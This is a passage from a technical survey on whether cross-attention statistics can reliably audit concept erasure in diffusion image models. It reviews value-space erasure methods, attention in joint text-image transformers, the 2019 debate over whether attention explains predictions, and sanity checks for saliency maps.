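Giving the end-of-text tokens B's keys barely changed the model's picture of A, while giving them only B's values moved it about halfway to B. This is good evidence that content matters more than attention weight for these tokens. However, the comparison favours the values, because the start marker takes over 90 per cent of the attention and new keys for the end-of-text tokens can only redistribute the rest.

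Wang and colleagues disagree with Yi and colleagues about which tokens carry the prompt's content. They set the values of either the words or the end-of-text tokens to zero and found that the words carried more of what made the picture distinctive. I think the start marker may also explain this disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted it among the words, so when they tested the end-of-text tokens alone, they also zeroed the value of the token that gets most of the attention. That could spoil the picture for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning. I give more weight to the result from Yi and colleagues because they kept the marker in every test and averaged over many prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues show a few examples.

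Two methods from 2026 build on AdaVD, and both show that a concept is more than one direction. Upman and colleagues argue that the value vector for Snoopy also contains features that other cartoon characters share. They collect the value vectors of $m$ concepts they want to keep as the rows of a matrix $B$ and subtract along a corrected direction,

$$d=\left(\tfrac{1}{m}B^{\top}B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}v_t$$

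This reduces the weight of the shared features by an amount that $\gamma$ controls. Pictures of other characters stayed closer to the originals, and Snoopy's score fell further, to 19.4. But when the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey was less fully erased than under AdaVD, with a score of 22.6 compared with 19.9.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) instead removes many directions at once, using the projector $P=I-EE^{\top}$. The columns of $E$ are the directions to erase, minus whatever they share with concepts to keep. The method then searches for text vectors that still bring the concept back and, whenever it finds a strong one, adds its direction to $E$. This search would be unnecessary if a single projection removed all of the concept's content.

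Value-space erasure still does not remove a concept in the strong sense. AdaVD and the method from Upman and colleagues intervene while the model runs and do not change its weights, so anyone who can switch off the intervention gets the concept back. The same is true of the adapter from Mola and colleagues.

### Routes that an average or a word map misses

Averaging attention weights over heads can hide which weight applies to which content, even if both are known. Suppose "cat" has a weight of 0.6 in one head, where its cat content is 3, and a weight of 0.2 in another, where its content is 0. The average weight is 0.4 and the heads together deliver 1.8. If an edit swaps the two weights, the average is still 0.4 but the heads deliver only 0.6, a loss of two thirds. To avoid this, one has to multiply weight by content in each head before combining the heads.

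Averaging over layers has the same problem. *Seg4Diff* (2025) disturbed attention one layer at a time in a diffusion transformer, a newer kind of image model. Disturbing layer 9 produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while disturbing any other layer did only minor damage. An average that counts all layers equally doesn't reflect how much more layer 9 matters.

A concept can also persist through the U-Net's self-attention and other layers that process only the image. Yi and colleagues tested how long the model needs the prompt by replacing it with an empty one partway through generation. The average CLIP score was 0.305 when the prompt was present for only the first 20 of 50 steps, and 0.310 when it was present throughout. After those first steps, the model can finish the picture largely from what is already in it. For prompts like these, more than half of the data in an attention statistic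 averaged over all 50 steps comes from steps in which the model could do without the prompt.

This may not hold for every concept. A CLIP score is coarse and could miss a change in whose face appears. That detail comes from the later steps, which is why Lu and colleagues train MACE mainly on them.

Without a prompt, there is no target word, so its share of attention is zero by definition, whatever the picture shows. Attention maps still form. *Seg4Diff* shows maps for all 77 tokens from generation without a prompt, 75 of them padding, and individual padding tokens attend to distinct, meaningful regions of the image. So a clean-looking region in a map doesn't imply that a word produced it. A model that no longer responds to "cat" might still draw a cat from an empty prompt or from specially chosen starting noise, and some recovery tests use these methods.

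### Why FLUX is harder to measure

Everything so far assumes that there is a layer where image positions attend to words and to nothing else. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have no such layer. They put the text tokens and image positions into one long sequence and run self-attention over all of it:

$$M=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{txt}};Q_{\text{img}}]\,[K_{\text{txt}};K_{\text{img}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

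The resulting matrix has four blocks: text attending to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses the image-to-text block as the counterpart of cross-attention. That's a sensible choice, but its values don't mean the same thing as cross-attention values in a U-Net.

Each row of the attention matrix adds up to 1 over text and image together, so a word's share can fall simply because image positions attend more to one another. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens for Stable Diffusion 3. If attention were perfectly even, all the text together would get 7.5 per cent of it and a single token about 0.02 per cent. Dividing a word's share by the total for text makes the figure comparable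 with a U-Net's, but discards the information about how much the image draws on the text.

It's also harder to say which tokens belong to the concept. The 333 text tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 are 77 from CLIP and 256 from a second encoder called T5, so every word appears at least twice. Both models also condense the prompt into a single CLIP vector and use it to rescale the activations in every layer, so the prompt can affect the image in a way that attention maps don't measure.

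The text tokens also change as the image develops. In a U-Net, the word vectors stay fixed while image positions read from them. In a joint layer, each text token also takes in information from the image and the other text tokens. By the tenth layer, the position that started as "cat" may hold other information, and some information about the cat may be in other positions. *Padding Tone* found evidence of this in FLUX, where the padding carried almost no information about the prompt when it left the text encoder. The researchers ran the model with the full prompt but replaced the words with blank padding before each attention block, so the image could draw only on the padding that had been processed with the prompt. The pictures had a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for a completely blank prompt and 0.33 for the normal one. The padding had therefore picked up part of the prompt's meaning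 during generation, mostly its look and mood. But pictures from the words alone also scored 0.33, so the model didn't need the padding to follow the prompt.

FLUX also has sinks. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found them near the boundary between text and image, at certain text positions and at a corner of the picture. Text position 7 was the most attended position in 13 per cent of the heads they examined, across many different prompts. A concept's name at that position could receive a lot of attention because of its place in the sentence. Moving the word and measuring again would be a simple control. A sink dominated only 3 to 5 per cent of heads, but an auditor can't simply discard those heads, because disabling them changed the pictures' scores more than disabling other heads did.

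The sinks also move without any edit. In FLUX, the share of the strongest sinks that were in the image rather than the text rose from 41 to 50 per cent between the early and late steps of generation. An auditor comparing two models therefore has to compare them at the same step.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, tried to erase a concept from FLUX by setting all the attention weights on its word to zero. This worked for simple prompts, but the model drew the concept again when the spelling was slightly altered, because the text encoder split the word into different tokens that the block didn't cover. An audit that tracks a fixed list of tokens could likewise find almost no attention to the listed word while the concept enters through a token that isn't on the list. The final method in *EraseAnything++* keeps an attention penalty but combines it with training that changes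 the output directly.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a partial repair in 2020, in work on language models. Instead of the weight alone, they measure the length of the vector that a token actually contributes:

$$\lVert M_{ij}\,W_O v_j\rVert=M_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$$

Here $W_O$ is the matrix that converts a head's output into the form the rest of the network uses. In BERT, a language model from 2018, they found that the markers separating sentences receive a lot of attention but contribute little because their value vectors are short. Weighting by length corrects for sinks of that kind. It also detects the simplest case of value-space erasure, where the prompt is just "Snoopy" and AdaVD projects out the whole vector. The word's contribution then falls to zero even though its attention weight does not.

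Weighting doesn't solve the problem that other tokens can also carry the content. In the worked example, the weighted contribution of "cat" falls from 1.0 to 0.2 when the edit moves attention, the same 80 per cent fall as before. We can see that nothing has been lost only by adding up the contributions of all the tokens.

A vector's length also doesn't show its direction. UCE gives "Van Gogh" the value vector of "art", which may be just as long, so the weighted map could look the same after the artist's style was removed. Two long contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel out.

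A better measure would be the sum from the start of the worked example, $\sum_j M_{ij}(u\cdot v_j)$, calculated separately for each head over all tokens, including the end-of-text tokens. It accounts for both weight and direction. But it requires a direction $u$ that reliably represents the concept in that layer, and finding one means training a probe or something similar. Even then, the sum would measure only what the prompt supplies and would miss whatever the model can draw without being asked.

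## Do attention weights explain what a model does?

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention in 2019, before anyone used it to audit image models. Many text classifiers then had an attention layer, and papers often displayed its weights as a heat map over the words to explain the classifier's decision. Critics asked whether the highlighted words had caused the decision.

The argument depends on the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, which *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) credits to Jacovi and Goldberg. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a hostile film review is plausible because it makes sense to a reader, but it's faithful only if the classifier relied on that word. A faithful explanation might also make no sense to a reader.

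*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two checkable conditions. The first, agreement, requires the importance scores to predict the effects of intervening on the model, within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires the intervention to put the model in a kind of state that its training covered. Otherwise, the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Much of the 2019 dispute was about whether the experiments were valid in this sense.

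### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two expectations for a faithful explanation: attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that produces one vector per word. It reads the text in both directions, so each vector can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They trained such models to judge film reviews, sort news articles, find diagnoses in hospital notes and answer questions, among other tasks.

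One study compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much deleting the word changes the prediction. The study measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, the average τ between attention and the gradient was 0.37, and between attention and leave-one-out it was about 0.3. For posts about hockey or baseball, τ with the gradient was only about 0.1.

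Kendall's τ compares the order of all the words, so the arbitrary order of hundreds of irrelevant ones could have lowered these figures. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, which usually agreed with each other much better than with attention.

Agreement was also much higher in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. In that model, τ between attention weights and gradients was at least 0.65 on every classification task. Attention was a better guide to a word's importance when the vector at the word's position held information about that word alone.

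Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the adversarial weights came close to the maximum difference from the originals.

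On one task, changing the attention weights did change the prediction when the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few highly predictive words decide these cases.

### Removing the words with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer instead of moving the weights around. They set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the average would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training, which could have made the test invalid. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

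In models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. One reason may be that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same answer.

They also removed items one after another until the decision flipped. If a ranking reflects importance well, removing items in that order should flip the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient often took fewer still. For every model that had an encoder (the part that lets words' vectors draw on their context), the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

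In models that attended to individual words, researchers often had to remove a large share of the text, including many words with tiny weights. Small weights can add up. If one word has a weight of 0.2 and 200 others have 0.004 each, the 200 together hold four fifths of the attention. In an audit, then, a low weight on one token doesn't show that low-weighted tokens are unimportant as a group.

The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions flipped after fewer removals when each word's vector could draw only on its close neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions. Stable Diffusion's text encoder also spreads a word's meaning to later tokens, so its cross-attention resembles the cases in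 which attention did badly.

### Why adversarial weights are not a rival model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the experiment with adversarial weights. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the text, and it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights with ones that no trained attention layer had produced.

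They also chose the weights separately for each text. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one number, the prediction. It's unsurprising that such weights exist. A real alternative would be a model with one set of parameters that attends differently across the whole dataset and still makes the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that even a second explanation wouldn't make the first one false, because people offer attention as one possible explanation, not the only one.

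This reply seems right about the adversarial weights. It doesn't affect the weak correlations or the results from Serrano and Smith, whose removals stayed closer to the model's normal behaviour.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on binary classification tasks:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained a model that had to give every word the same weight. On the news articles from AG News, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Where a model hardly needs attention, the fact that shuffled weights leave its predictions alone is no evidence against attention as explanation.
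- **Random seeds.** They retrained the model from eight different starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, which makes the large adversarial changes there less impressive.
- **Borrowed weights.** They built a simple network that sees each word in isolation and forced it to use weights from another model. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help.
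- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words.

In the last test, write $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ for the predictions of the adversary and the base model, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ for their attention weights. The adversary minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

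where TVD is the distance between the predictions, KL is a measure of how far the weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes them apart.

The table gives the F1 scores of the simple network with different borrowed weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
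| Base model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The base model's weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned itself on all four tasks. This is good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words, since the weights helped a network with no access to context. The adversary's weights were much worse on three tasks. On anaemia they were just as good, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few informative words that even the adversary couldn't avoid attending to.

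But the results from the trained adversary also support the critics. On the long film reviews, an adversary's attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the base model's, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the base model, and its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. A model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide one true, faithful interpretation.

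This may be the most useful result in the debate for an auditor because, like an audit, it compares two models. The adversary and the base model made nearly the same predictions with very different attention, so a large change in attention after an edit doesn't imply a large change in what the model does. However, the adversary was trained to make its attention weights differ from the base model's, and models built to show misleading attention are also trained to change their weights. Most safety edits don't have this aim, but MACE and Forget-Me-Not are exceptions because both train directly on the attention maps.

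### How a classifier can ignore its own weights

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a simple reason why shuffling the weights often changes so little. Let $h_i$ be the vector at word $i$, $\alpha_i$ its attention weight, and $W$ and $b$ the parameters of the final layer. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$W\sum_i\alpha_i h_i+b=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(Wh_i+b)$$

Each bracket on the right is the score the classifier would give if all the attention were on word $i$. The real score is the average of these, weighted by attention. If every bracket has the same value, the real score has that value too, whatever the weights are.

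Ordinary classifiers come close to this. On the news articles, putting all the attention on a single word gave an average probability of 0.887 for the class that the model had correctly predicted. The encoder had already stored the answer at most positions, so the attention weights hardly affected the prediction.

Tutek and Šnajder tried to fix this by keeping each word's vector closer to the word itself. One method penalises the distance between the two during training. Another also trains the model to fill in missing words. With the distance penalty, the figure of 0.887 fell to 0.615, and predictions depended far more on attention. On long film reviews, replacing the learned weights with uniform ones lowered F1 by 10.0 points for the ordinary model and 56.2 points for the penalised model. The penalty itself had lowered F1 on these reviews by only 1.2 points.

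The improvement wasn't consistent. With another common form of attention, the model that also filled in missing words lost 15.3 points under uniform weights, while the ordinary model lost 18.6. Even when a model depends on its attention weights, they may not explain its output faithfully, because the vector for a highlighted word may still contain information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder themselves say the method isn't foolproof.

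A preliminary experiment suggests that the problem grows with depth. Uniform weights lowered the ordinary model's score by 10.0 points with one recurrent layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. Today's models have dozens of layers, but most of those layers have attention, so the trend may not hold for them. An auditor can't use the remedy, because it requires retraining, which would change the model being audited.

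### When the output does not determine the weights

In the experiments above, different weights gave nearly the same prediction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that different weights can give exactly the same output.

Take one attention head, with its weights in a matrix $A$. Let $T$ hold each token's value vector after the head's output matrix, with one row per token, so that the head's output is $AT$. If there are $n$ tokens and value vectors have length $d_v$, then $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent rows. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are combinations of others, and there are changes $\tilde A$ that cancel out:

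$$\tilde A\,T=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad(A+\tilde A)\,T=AT$$

The new weights must also add up to 1, which removes one more dimension and leaves at least $n-d_v-1$ directions for each position. The new weights can't be negative either, but softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

Very different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The middle token loses nearly all its attention, but the rest of the network receives the same input.

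In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so the proof applies to texts longer than 65 tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a prompt has 77 tokens and the value vectors in the highest-resolution layers have length 40, which leaves at least 36 free directions. In the other layers the value vectors are longer than the prompt, and the proof doesn't apply.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention agreed less as texts grew longer than 64 tokens. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked at the markers between sentences, but effective attention did not. Effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights are unique and still add up to 1.

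In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. A head can use only weights that some set of queries and keys would produce. The matrix of scores $QK^T$ has a rank no higher than the length of a key, so short keys rule out many of the alternative weights. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, but still not unique.

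An edit that changes the key matrices could in principle change the attention weights without changing the head's output, but there is no particular reason to expect this from ordinary edits. The theorem therefore shows that a change in an attention map can be meaningless, but not that it usually is. An auditor could check whether a particular change is meaningful by comparing effective attention in the original and edited models.

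Brunner and colleagues also measured how much the vector at each position in BERT still depends on the word that started there. That word's median contribution was 30.6 per cent after the first layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more at 30 per cent of positions. A trained linear map could still identify the original word from the last layer's vector 93 per cent of the time. Attention to the word "cat" in a deep layer is therefore attention to a vector that comes mostly from other words but can still be recognised as "cat".

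### High weight on a word that counts against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that supports a prediction from one that opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They took the input $x^*$ with the largest weight, removed it from the full input $x$, and calculated the change in the model's confidence $f$ in its original answer $\hat y$:

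$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If $\Delta C$ is positive, the input that the explanation highlighted supported the answer. If it's negative, the model became more confident without that input, which counts as a violation.

Raw attention violated the test in 31 per cent of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28 per cent on news articles and 40 per cent on questions about images. If the direction of the effect were random, the rate would be 50 per cent. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, cut the rates to 2, 3 and 6 per cent. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors didn't solve the problem, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. Removing an input can itself confuse a model, so they averaged the results over three ways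 of removing inputs.

The sign of the effect matters especially after a safety edit. A model edited with ESD, for example, has to respond to the word "nude" to steer away from nudity. Strong attention to the word after the edit could therefore be part of successful suppression, so it doesn't prove that the edit failed.

### Evidence from larger language models

Most of these classifiers had a single attention layer and output one label. They are now outdated, and their numerical results don't apply to a transformer that generates text or images. Some studies from 2026 address similar questions in generative language models, but the models tested are small by current standards.

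In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to function words and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer, and left the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Prediction didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, and it seemed to get worse in the larger LLaMA model, though that result rests on two runs. In OPT, small losses over longer distances cancelled out small gains over short ones.

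They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors rather than the attention they receive. The experiment supports this only weakly. The intervention was mild, raising the average attention weight in the smaller LLaMA model from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away.

They also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. When a fact was 80 tokens back, OPT ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 84.0 per cent of trials, compared with 58.5 per cent for the smaller LLaMA model. But attention fades more slowly in OPT, so this comparison is consistent with the link between slower fading and better retrieval that they set out to refute.

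*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) bears more directly on suppression, because its prompts told a language model not to say a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to say the word, average attention to it was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it said the word anyway. Average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. An auditor who saw only these averages couldn't have told whether the model had obeyed, though averaging over heads and layers could hide a few heads that differ.

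*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five kinds of inserted message, and only one changed a model's behaviour. That message ranked in the middle for attention received, while the message that received the most had no effect. The paper concludes that the amount of attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect. Its data, from 36 matched cases, suggest that high attention isn't sufficient. The claim that attention isn't necessary would matter most for interpreting low attention after an edit, but the data provide much less evidence for it, because the two messages that received the least attention also had no effect.

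### From "this word mattered" to "this knowledge is gone"

The debate asked whether a high weight marks a word that mattered for one prediction. An audit starts from a low or altered weight and infers that the model no longer has some knowledge. This inference needs at least four premises:

1. A low weight on the word's position means that the position has little influence on the output.
2. The concept can reach the output only through that position.
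3. What happens with the tested prompts also happens with other inputs.
4. A model that doesn't use a concept no longer has it.

Some results in this debate support linking attention weight to influence. Highly weighted sentences usually mattered more than random ones, and a simpler network performed better with the borrowed weights. But these results mainly concern high weights, and the evidence on low weights is less favourable. Words that attention ranked low often turned out to be influential when measured by gradients, and decisions often didn't change until many low-weighted words had been removed.

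The evidence goes more strongly against the claim that a concept can reach the output only through its own word. Three findings show information moving away from the word it came from: the contrast between models with and without an encoder, the measurements of mixing in BERT, and the classifiers in which most positions already held the answer. The best case for an auditor would be one like diabetes, where a few telling words decide the outcome. A prompt that contains only "Snoopy" seems similar because a single name carries the concept, but in Stable Diffusion the end-of-text tokens can carry it too.

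None of these studies tested whether low attention on one set of inputs predicts anything about other inputs. Jain and Wallace, for instance, asked what caused a given prediction, and a faithful answer for one text might not hold for another.

They also didn't test whether a model that doesn't use some knowledge has lost it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't settle this, because it might correctly show that knowledge of gas pumps played no part in producing one of Mola and colleagues' garbage trucks, although the frozen weights still contained that knowledge.

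An edit can also weaken the case for trusting attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended learned attention weights partly on the grounds that the attention layer was trained together with the rest of the network. UCE calculates the edited key and value matrices rather than training them with the rest of the network, so evidence that attention is informative in ordinary models may not apply to the edited one.

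Two methods from the debate could still help an auditor. As in the test with random seeds, the auditor could measure a baseline, here how much attention changes after a harmless edit of similar size. If harmless edits produce the same change as the safety edit, that change means little. Swapping attention weights was a doubtful way to refute explanations, but it could help find leftover knowledge. An auditor could run the edited model with the original model's attention maps, much as Hertz and colleagues reused maps to preserve a picture's layout. If the concept returned with these maps but not with maps from an unrelated prompt, the edited model could still draw it, and the edit would have done little more than redirect attention. If the concept didn't return, the knowledge might be gone, but the edit might also have changed only the value vectors, or the old maps might no longer fit the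 edited network.

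## Does attention give the right verdict when the answer is known?

A control is a case where the auditor already knows the answer and can check a measurement against it. A harmless edit of similar size is one example. Researchers who study image classifiers have argued since 2018 about controls for saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it supposedly mattered to the classifier's answer. People read these maps much as they read attention maps.

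### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried that researchers often judged saliency methods by how good the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they compared some popular maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier. Several of the maps looked very similar to that output.

They then proposed two tests. The first replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, either block by block from the output down or in only one layer. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the classifier learned. The second retrains the network on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps can't show how pictures relate to labels.

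Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided BackProp is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. Its maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random, and they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant after the labels were shuffled. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM, also failed.

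Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the pixels of the picture, so features of the picture appear in the resulting map. The outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network. The signs of the map's values were scrambled almost at once, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero, but the correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs.

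The picture could also show through in attention maps, because attention weights are never negative and so have no signs to scramble. Suppose all the image positions on a horse have roughly the same features, and all the background positions share roughly another set. Positions with the same features have the same query, so they give a word the same weight, even if the query and key matrices are random. The map for any word then has two tones and a sharp horse-shaped boundary. The horse will sometimes be the brighter part by chance, and a heat map rescaled to its own minimum and maximum will then look like a good map of "horse".

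### What the critics of these tests found

Nobody in the later dispute defended maps that ignore the model. The critics argued about what it means to pass or fail.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed some of the failures to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a map from a random network might too. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method were sound. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would look different from a random network's. In one, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. The trained network's Guided BackProp maps covered only the espresso, while those from a random network covered both photographs, so Guided BackProp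 passed, as the plain gradient did.

The same problem affects erasure studies whose prompts name one object, which the model usually draws in the centre. A prompt for two objects side by side is a better test, because the auditor knows which half of the picture the map should cover. Yona and Greenfeld add that if both methods pass, the test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

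Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the randomisation tests disagreed with another way of judging maps. They replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies, one by one, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided BackProp did better on this test than the gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomisation test.

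One reason is that noise scores well on randomisation tests. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that outputs random speckle would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the model's weights.

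The distance $D$ between an original and an edited model's attention maps has the same weakness. For two maps with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the average squared difference is

$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}$$

When the means and variances are fixed, $D$ grows as the covariance falls. An edit that only made the attention map noisier could produce a larger $D$ than one that cleanly moved attention to a new object.

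The other reason is that the test leaves part of the network intact. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a classifier called ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, because a skip connection carried the signal around that layer. A faithful map should then stay much the same. Safety edits also leave most of a model unchanged, so we should expect many of its attention maps to change little even after a successful edit.

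Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check of whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank methods that pass. This seems right for an audit too.

Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two repaired versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and report that both made the results more reliable. One averages over many noisy samples to reduce the effect of chance. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing pairs of maps. The longer paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), also lists the order in which layers are randomised as a fault of the original test.

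Destroying all of a model's weights tends to scatter its attention map, but other causes can scatter it too. The second repair might encourage an auditor to treat a scattered map as a sign of lost knowledge, so the auditor also needs to know what happens to the map when the knowledge is still there.

A simple change can also be enough to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gets gradient-times-input to pass by comparing the gradients for all labels instead of only the chosen one and setting irrelevant features to zero. The paper calls for subtler checks that disrupt the network less. A safety edit changes a model much less than randomizing its weights does, so a map that passes the original test may still be too crude to reveal what the edit did. Results from one kind of model may also not hold for another, since *Investigating sanity checks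 for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that conclusions about image classifiers don't carry over directly to text.

### Four controls for a safety edit

The tests on classifiers suggest four controls for attention statistics after an edit.

| Control | What the auditor knows | What a useful statistic should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The model has learned nothing | Differ clearly from its value in the original model |
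| A concept never learned | The concept is absent | Set the value that counts as "removed" |
| An equally large edit to an unrelated concept | The edit had another target | Stay close to its original value |
| A model known to keep the concept | The concept is present but suppressed | Differ from its value for a concept never learned |

A U-Net with random weights can't generate a recognisable image, so the auditor has to give it half-finished images from the original model. A milder test randomises only the query and key matrices of one layer. If the attention map for "horse" still traces the horse, the outline comes from the image features, not from what the layer learned about the word.

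**A concept never learned.** An invented word is easy to try and shows how the original model distributes attention to a word without a meaning. A model trained without the concept is a better control, and it needn't be as large as Stable Diffusion. Pham, Marshall and colleagues trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), leaving one digit out of the second model's training data. They used the pair to check a recovery test, but a similar pair with cross-attention could show what attention looks like when a model never learned the concept.

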